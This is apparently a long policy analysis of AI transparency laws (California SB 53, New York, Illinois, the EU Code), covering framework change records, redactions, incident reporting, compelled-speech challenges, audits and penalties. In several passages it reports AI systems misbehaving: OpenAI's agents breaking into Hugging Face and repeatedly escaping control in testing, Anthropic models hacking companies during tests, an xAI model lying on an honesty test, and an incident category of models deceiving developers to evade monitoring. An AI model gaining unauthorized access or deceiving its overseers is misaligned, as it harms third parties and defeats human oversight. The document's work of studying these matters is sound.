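Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, has more material changes than any other revision in the study. Anthropic would have paused training under version 2.2 if a new model needed stronger security than it had in place, but it now promises to delay development as needed only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also turned some safety measures into recommendations for the whole industry and began to publish regular risk reports.

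Anthropic said it wanted unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". There is a reasonable case for this, because a pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on. The objection is that the new promise lapses in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

Zhu criticizes how Anthropic explained the revision. In an account of about 14,000 words, the company was open about dropping the pause commitment. But it left out 27 of the 86 material changes and described another 31 only vaguely. For example, it did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also announced a new schedule for risk reports without saying that it had removed the fourfold trigger for reassessment.

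Anthropic has published a redline for each of the four revisions since then, the last in July. When new versions come out about once a month, a clear record of changes is more useful than a yearly review.

The record is worse for the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the first three were no longer available. In the March entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". This explanation may well satisfy the law, but without the old text nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

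### What a change record should hold

SB 53 requires a justification, which explains why a framework changed, but doesn't require the developer to list what changed. Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change with its direction. An entry for an invented company might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, published and in force on 1 June 2027; replaces 2.0 of 15 January 2027 |
| Commitment | Section 4.2, tests for help with biological weapons |
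| Old text | "We test every model every six months." |
| New text | "We test every model every twelve months." |
| Direction | Weaker |
| Reason | "The last three rounds found no change between releases." |
| Approved by | Chief risk officer |

A critic could reply that finding nothing in three rounds of testing is a poor reason to stop, but couldn't make that argument if the developer had recorded the change only as "updated testing schedule".

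The record also needs a redline, because a company might leave a change off the list. A redline alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show which edits matter. Zhu examined the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found 15 blocks of edits, six of them purely editorial. The other nine produced five material changes, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of those in the redline or its other notes.

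Finally, the company should keep every version online, including replacement files with small corrections, and send the regulator a copy of each on the day it is published. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted material for five years, but it doesn't require them to keep superseded frameworks online. Word processors produce redlines automatically, so the company only has to decide which changes are material and whether they strengthen or weaken the framework, which the people who approved the revision should already know.

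## What to publish and what to give only to the regulator

The law has to specify who receives each disclosure, because the public, customers, outside researchers, auditors and regulators can each use it in ways the others can't.

Anyone can read a published report. A journalist can compare it with the developer's promises from last year, and a voter can press for a stricter law. A customer such as a hospital can switch developers or add its own safeguards, but only if it knows which version of a model it bought and where that version failed. Outside researchers can repeat a test and find its flaws, but they need the test settings as well as the score.

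Auditors can compare a company's claims with its internal records. Regulators can demand more information, impose penalties and warn other companies. They also receive confidential reports from several developers, so they could notice if three developers had the same near miss. But regulators have few staff, and publishing the facts that are safe to share lets outside experts help with the work.

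Publication is therefore the better default. A drafter who wants to give an item only to the regulator should be able to name the harm that publishing it would cause, such as an attacker learning a method or a rival copying a trade secret, but embarrassment to the company doesn't count.

### Where California and the EU draw the line

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents from a state agency, but incident reports, summaries on internal use and whistleblowers' reports to the state are exempt.

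Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may still send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The act doesn't include the same permission for the summaries on internal use. A drafter copying the act should add it, because a federal agency might be the best judge of whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

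The state's annual report on incidents will leave out company names, but the law covers so few developers that a detail or two could still identify the company. The office can prevent this only by making the report vaguer.

The EU Code gives the regulator far more and the public less. Measure 10.2 calls for companies to publish summaries only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A published summary of a Model Report must broadly describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The measure doesn't specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first.

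For a company that operates in both places, the two designs partly make up for each other. European readers can download the documents that California requires, but California's officials have no right to the Model Report. A US state could get much of this information with little extra work by requiring developers to send it any safety report they have already given to another government.

### What a developer may redact

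SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York allows redactions on the same grounds and requires the same retention period, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

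This rule requires developers to say what kind of text they removed and why, so a black bar marked "confidential" would not satisfy it. An adequate note might read, "We removed two sentences on how testers got past our biology filter, on public safety grounds, because the method still works." Readers would learn that the filter has a known weakness, but not how to exploit it.

The trade-secret ground is the easiest to apply too broadly. California's general trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company could argue that almost any unpublished test result meets this definition. No official reviews redactions before publication, and the unredacted text stays with the company unless the attorney general obtains it in an investigation.

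A large developer can also avoid the rule on justifying redactions, because it has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments. If it leaves an awkward result out of a summary, it has made no redaction to justify. A better rule would require the developer to list the kinds of information it left out of a summary for confidentiality and give the reason for each.

The act doesn't specify when the five years start either. A drafter could require the company to keep the text for five years after it last offers the model, since customers may use a model released in 2027 well into the 2030s.

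### One result at three levels of detail

An invented developer tests a model on 100 virology questions, and its threshold for concern is 70. It could publish this:

> The model answered 62 questions correctly with its safeguards on and 74 with them off. Because 74 is above our threshold, we released the model only with a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests. In our tests, the filter let through 3 of 500 such requests.

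The company should publish this version. It shows that the case for release depends on the filter, which is what a critic would want to examine. An attacker learns only that the filter sometimes fails, which is true of all filters.

The second level explains the score:

> With safeguards off and ten attempts at each question, the model scored 22, 20, 18 and 14 out of 25 on the test's four topics, which we name in the annex. We attach the transcripts for a random sample of questions, with the most sensitive answers removed.

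This version suits auditors and researchers who have accepted confidentiality terms. They could use it to check whether the topic the model does best on is the one that matters most for making a weapon. The public shouldn't get the topic names, because an attacker could use them to work out which kind of help is worth seeking from the model.

The third level contains the three requests that got through the filter, the wording that defeated it, and the model's full answers. Only government biosecurity specialists and outside evaluators with the same clearance should see it. They could read it on the company's premises, since a copy in the regulator's files could also be stolen.

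California guarantees the public only a summary of the first level, and that summary could omit all four numbers. California law doesn't entitle anyone to the other two levels. In Europe, the AI Office should receive something close to the second level, because the Model Report must include random examples from each relevant test.

### Incident reports

Incidents are the strongest argument for a confidential channel. A developer that has just lost control of a model may not know what happened or whether the weakness behind it is still open. If its first report were published immediately, attackers could learn of the weakness before anyone fixed it, and the company's lawyers would want to wait until every sentence was certain. A regulator can accept an early, incomplete report that is corrected later.

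SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind covers deception even if it causes no harm, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it. California requires only four items in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same four, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Members of the public can also file reports in both states.

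| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock or sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk; the report goes to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
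| EU Code | 2 days | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure |
| | 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights |
| | 10 days | A death |
| | 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 8 March. If the signs supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the New York report is due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 8 March, so its report would be due on 23 March. New York's wording is better because it gives a company no reason to delay its investigation.

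The European deadlines give a company longer to report a death than a stolen model, probably because the harm from a theft or an infrastructure failure can still be spreading while officials wait for the report. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must also send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These reports must include the root cause, which California and New York don't require.

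California's definition may not cover the most discussed incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It caused no known death or injury, so it would count only under the deception item. OpenAI could argue that its agents had attacked another company's systems rather than deceived OpenAI, or that the episode showed no materially higher catastrophic risk. The attorney general could dispute both points, but a reporting duty shouldn't depend on winning that argument. A drafter could add "a model gains unauthorized access to a computer system outside its test environment" to the definition. That would also cover the cases in which Anthropic's models hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, mentioned in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

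Other US disclosure laws don't fill this gap. Listed companies must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. Merken and Scarcella point out that alarming behaviour in a test may trigger neither requirement. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, who may be the one who can stop the damage.

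Confidentiality should also have a time limit. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI incident rule could work similarly. The company would report to the regulator within 72 hours, notify anyone affected immediately, and publish an account of the incident once it has fixed the weakness or 90 days have passed. The regulator could extend the period if publication would still be dangerous.

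### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, a company can also object that the government has no right to make it speak. The First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
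| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | To commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | To commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

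A disclosure law's chances in court therefore depend heavily on whether the judges see the disclosure as commercial, factual and uncontroversial. Courts have become less predictable on all three points since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres. Later rulings blocked warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about whether they cause cancer, and scientists also disagree about catastrophic AI risk.

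The first major court test of AI disclosure rules concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because facts about training data help people choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the most lenient test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his warning that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

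xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It asked the court on 18 November to reverse the decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in effect in the meantime.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A lawyer who helped write a brief supporting California expects the state to win. But even if it wins under intermediate scrutiny, other developers would have better grounds to sue, and they could ask courts to suspend a disclosure duty during the case. xAI also argues that the California law it is challenging destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. SB 53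 should be less vulnerable to the trade secrets argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets. On vagueness, Judge Bernal noted that the challenged law follows the loose phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics. SB 53 has no such list for its "summaries" of assessments and results, which is another reason to write one.

### Facts and opinions about risk

On 9 November, in a case about two California climate laws, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the state can probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks.

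Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the court treated emissions disclosures differently from climate risk reports. A company's past emissions are facts about its own business that matter to investors, so the court treated their disclosure as commercial speech. A climate risk report requires predictions about laws, lawsuits and reputation, and judgments about how the company should respond. The court regarded these as opinions on a contested political subject and applied strict scrutiny.

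Much of what SB 53 requires looks like the first kind. A test score, a threshold, a release date and the extent of an outside evaluator's work are facts about the developer's own product. A summary of a catastrophic risk assessment looks more like the second, because it may include a prediction that a model could contribute to mass deaths.

California could reasonably reply that SB 53 requires a developer to summarize assessments made under its own framework, and that the developer can report that it found the risk negligible. In an earlier case on social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have. But SB 53 also requires large developers to write the framework, on topics the state chose. The link to a sale is also weaker than in the training-data case, because most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's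 customers.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to the product and its users, rather than for judgments. A frontier AI rule would then require a developer to state each threshold, the date it set that threshold, the score, and who decided to release the model, instead of explaining how dangerous the model is. These facts also make a disclosure checkable, so drafters lose little by following the advice. They can still get the company's opinion indirectly, by requiring it to disclose which conclusion its decision-makers recorded before the release.

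Giving opinions only to the regulator would not solve the problem by itself, because the company would still be compelled to speak. In another case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California duty to report on the risks that online services pose to children, even though those reports were confidential. Confidentiality may still help a state show that a duty isn't more extensive than necessary.

In the climate ruling, the court accepted the state's interest in reducing emissions partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting cut them by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It rejected another interest, preventing misleading speech, for lack of evidence. SB 53's findings cite no figures, so a legislature passing a similar law should put examples of missing or misleading safety reports on the record.

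An AI disclosure rule should also put facts, such as test results, and opinions, such as risk assessments, in separate numbered items, with a clause keeping each in force if a court strikes down the other. In the emissions case, the trial court must now decide whether the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions can be separated from the rest of the statute. If it can't, the court could strike down the whole statute.

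The November ruling is preliminary, and either side may seek further review. It also doesn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits.

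## Checking that disclosures are true and complete

A developer can meet every publication deadline with documents that are wrong. Suppose a company's framework promises that the chief risk officer will see all test results before each release, and the company's June system card reports a score of 62 on a virology test. An official checking the company must answer four questions, each requiring different evidence.

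| Question | In this case | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish the document? | Is there a system card for the June model? | Anyone, if dated copies exist |
| Does the document include everything required? | Did the model fail a test that the card omits? | Someone who can see the full list of tests; outsiders can only spot blank fields |
| Are its statements true? | Did the model really score 62? | Someone who repeats the test or reads its records |
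| Did the company keep its promises? | Did the chief risk officer see the results in time? | Someone with access to internal records, or a witness |

Outsiders can usually answer only the first question. The other three need someone with inside access, and the laws differ in who gets it. California relies on its attorney general and on employees who come forward. Illinois will add an auditor, and the EU can test the model itself.

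### The ban on false statements

All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, and Wilson Sonsini notes that each has a good-faith exception. The Illinois exception covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so it doesn't protect a developer who honestly believed an unreasonable statement.

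Suppose a company reports that its biology filter let through 3 of 500 dangerous requests, but a faulty script hid another 27 that got through. If its engineers had checked the script in the normal way, the exception should protect the company. But if one of them had warned a manager about the fault a week earlier, the company would find it hard to defend the figure as reasonable, even if the executive who approved the card believed it.

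The exception protects judgments much more than facts. A company that calls its risk "low" can usually find an expert who agrees, so an attorney general would have to show that no reasonable person could have reached that conclusion on the evidence. The ban works best on scores, dates and approvals, which is another reason to require companies to disclose them.

A ban on misleading statements does little to make disclosures complete. It should cover half-truths, such as publishing a model's test score with safeguards on while implying that no other score exists. But a developer that never mentions a test has made no statement about it, so there may be nothing to penalize unless the law requires that test to be disclosed.

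Illinois's act bans every frontier developer from making false statements about risk, but its section on civil penalties covers only large developers. A smaller developer that lied in its transparency report, or published none, would break the act without facing a fine under that section. Deleting the word "large" there would extend the fines to smaller developers.

### What investigators can demand

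In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer makes false statements, fails to file reports or violates its own framework. The Illinois emergency management agency can fine developers itself, but only over their registration forms and fees. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, while California's act does not, according to Wilson Sonsini. Enforcement in each state therefore depends largely on one office's priorities and its ability to obtain documents from an unwilling company.

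The dispute between California and OpenAI suggests how hard it can be to check a developer's disclosures. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

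The EU has stronger tools. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, and Article 101 lets it fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, including omissions that the state bans tend to miss. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and to appoint independent experts to do it. An official who doubted the score of 62 could have someone rerun the test.

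The three state acts grant no comparable power to test a model. The unit that would use the European power had 36 staff when enforcement began, so it can't repeat many tests. But a company that doesn't know which tests the unit will repeat has a reason to report all of them accurately.

### Employees who come forward

Sometimes only an employee knows that a company left out a test or skipped a review. Illinois prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and may take it to the state, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem, but journalists and the public aren't among the listed recipients.

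A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its directors and officers every quarter, except with those whom the report accuses.

The weak point of these whistleblower protections is their narrow definition of a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". This includes safety testers but may exclude contractors, or an engineer on the product team who sees a colleague delete a bad result. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) makes the same criticism of SB 53, whose eligibility rules lawmakers narrowed in late amendments. People outside the definition may still have protection under a state's general whistleblower law, but they would need a lawyer to tell them so, and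 someone deciding whether to risk a career may not consult one.

Remedies for retaliation also differ by state. Wilson Sonsini notes that a covered employee in California can sue over retaliation, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. The Illinois act gives no right to sue and sets no civil penalty for retaliation, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's legislators removed the whistleblower section from their bill, according to MultiState. But Connecticut's recent AI act copies California's protections, and its ban on retaliation has been in force since October 2026.

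Disclosure requirements should protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, and reports a false or missing disclosure. Excluding contractors would save companies very little, because most of the cost of a reporting channel comes from setting it up.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

An auditor can look for problems that nobody has reported. The Illinois audit works like this:

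1. The developer hires a third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days from that point.
2. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
3. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
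4. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how to improve. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, describe the methods and the information reviewed, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general.
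6. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The audit also covers the ban on false statements, so the auditor should check whether the company's claims were true as well as whether it followed its own procedures. The audit does not cover incident reports or whistleblower rules, which are in other sections of the act.

The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the report, so readers may not see the first one until well into 2028 or later. When state officials ask for the report, the developer only has to show them the redacted version. Yet the act exempts any unredacted version "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, which suggests that officials were expected to have one. The attorney general could still try to obtain the unredacted version in an investigation. It would be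 simpler to let officials read the full report at the developer's offices, as the auditor does.

The act also doesn't penalize an auditor who signs a false report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick another one next year. The fee can't depend on this year's result, but the auditor's chance of being hired again might.

There is good evidence that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and when their work is checked. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned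 auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Measuring smoke is easier than judging a safety framework, so the effect might be smaller in AI. But Illinois could copy most of the design cheaply. Large developers already have to share the cost of administering the act, and the state could add auditors' fees to what they are charged.

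### Why New York has no audit

New York's bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors. City & State (2025) reported that Governor Hochul then opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's. The final law doesn't include the audit requirement, and *Show Your Work*, a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, blames heavy industry influence for its removal. Cooley and MultiState both say that the enacted law requires no audit, although Capitol News Illinois describes New York as requiring a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

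The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill's audit requirement as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors and no agreed methods or safety standards to audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The NYU commentary answers that the 2028 start leaves time to develop methods, and that a legal duty will create demand for people who can use them. It also calls the audit modest, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own framework and doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. That reply is convincing for factual checks, such as whether a meeting took place, because an auditor can make them without an agreed science of AI risk.

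But it makes the audit depend on the framework. The commentary gives the example of a company writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find it had violated. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, of the watchdog group The Midas Project, expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework, because that document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She points out that in financial auditing, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, rather than the companies being audited.

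Cooley raises the concern for companies that an audit report could show regulators where to look, and that its findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. For the public, these uses are much of the benefit of an audit, but they also give companies a reason to choose a lenient auditor and redact heavily.

**California's auditor laws.** In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires audits, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework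 with third-party checks* describes SB 813's framework as voluntary.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029 and that unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits from that date. So California has begun to regulate auditors but has not yet added an audit requirement to SB 53. The Business Software Alliance objected that the state was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

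### What a fine costs

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.01% of the annual revenue of a $10 billion-a-year company, or about what it takes in every 53 minutes.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.01% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.03% |
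| FRONTIER Act (a bill), for a violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 0.9% |
| EU | The higher of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 3% |

Deterrence depends on how the fine compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the company expects a new model to bring in $500 million a year, or 5% of its revenue, and a promised test would delay the release by a week. Skipping the test gains it roughly $9.6 million in earlier sales. If the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is one in three, the expected fine is about $333,000. The attorney general would have to prove about 29 separate violations before the expected fines exceeded the gain.

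Total penalties could grow quickly if courts counted each false sentence or each day as a separate violation, but a company planning a release would probably assume one violation per document. Penalties set as a percentage of revenue, as in Europe, avoid this problem and grow with the company's revenue. Gallagher wrote that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in 2026, which would halve California's penalty as a percentage of revenue.

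This arithmetic leaves out most of what a company fears. A company publicly found to have lied about safety could lose customers such as banks and hospitals, which answer to their own regulators. Its safety researchers might leave. The European Commission could restrict the model's access to the European market, which would cost far more than any Californian fine. A company selling shares to the public also risks lawsuits from investors who relied on its statements. This is no longer a remote possibility, because Anthropic had filed an amended registration statement for a share offering by November 2026.

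Other laws also carry penalties. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people misled. At one violation per customer, misleading 400 customers would be enough to match the maximum fine under SB 53. Courts can also order a company to change its practices.

None of these consequences is certain, and reputational damage is the least reliable. It hurts a company only if people notice the breach and have a better alternative. Large fines would matter most for violations that never make the news, such as a missing test result.

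### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first model it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research once a model reached that level. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the framework, saying it did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

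Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had explained this reading in the system card, and that its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

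The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could know this, because the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't think the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI published its framework and a system card, but there is a dispute over whether it kept a promise in the framework. The answer depends on the meaning of a sentence that the company wrote itself. If the framework had always meant what OpenAI says it meant, there was no breach. If the system card in effect changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the old promise arguably still applied on the day of release.

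Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A statute could treat developers' frameworks the same way. If a commitment had two reasonable readings, the stricter one would bind the developer until it published a revision. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly before a release instead of explaining themselves afterwards. Some might write clear but weaker commitments, though readers could at least see that they were weak.

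The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since then. This is weak evidence of whether OpenAI complied, because the office would act the same way if it had found no violation, was still investigating or had never looked.

Gallagher describes two other cases. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests, which it did not publish with the update. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so the group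 suspected that the updated mode had already been running on the new model.

The case against xAI is clearer, but it dates from August 2025, before SB 53. A week after promising not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test, the company released one that lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Had SB 53 been in force, the attorney general could have asked a court whether the framework contained that exception. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its descriptions deserve some caution, but both the threshold and the score were public.

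California's November complaint against OpenAI includes claims about disclosure. The state alleges that the company misled the public with assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with secure test environments and robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

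These claims closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's first page instead cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute. Even so, it is significant that California's most prominent action against a frontier developer leads with general laws that offer injunctions and flexible penalties.

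Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as a passage in Anthropic's registration statement about harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure it.

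California is suing over statements that it considers too reassuring, while the advocacy groups are using alarming ones as evidence. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safest to publish as little as possible about risk. A legislature could reduce this problem by providing that a truthful risk disclosure required by law is not in itself proof of wrongdoing. It should still allow the disclosure as evidence of what the company knew, so that companies can't escape liability for a risk just by disclosing it.

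### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Some critics think this checking misses the point, because perfect compliance with a weak plan achieves little. Gallagher argues that companies under competitive pressure will write rules they find acceptable. She quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that its strict commitments created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

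If he is right about the pressure, legally binding promises could make it worse. A developer could avoid a costly safeguard by dropping the promise or by concluding that its model hadn't crossed the threshold. Verification can catch a false score, but it is much less useful for catching a doubtful judgment about what the score means.

Experience in other fields is mixed. A US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing, or face fines of more than $10,000 a day. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% of about 4,200 trials had met the deadline. Whether something was published is the easiest of the four questions to check, and a public register made the failures obvious, but many companies and universities still ignored the duty because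 the government had not fined anyone.

Disclosure can also make conduct worse. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing patient death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) found signs that providers were avoiding the sickest patients to keep their published rates low. AI developers could similarly choose tests that their models are sure to pass.

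The best evidence on the other side comes from mining. Since 2010, mine owners listed on US stock markets have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, even though the same records were already on a government website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these mines with others and found that citations and injuries fell by roughly a tenth. Putting the records in front of investors and executives seems to have been enough to improve safety. The climate rulings in California rested partly on a similar finding, that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by several percent.

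Mine owners were reporting past injuries and violations, whereas a frontier AI framework contains mostly plans. The mining study therefore gives more support to requiring developers to disclose test results, incidents and release decisions than to requiring another description of their approach.

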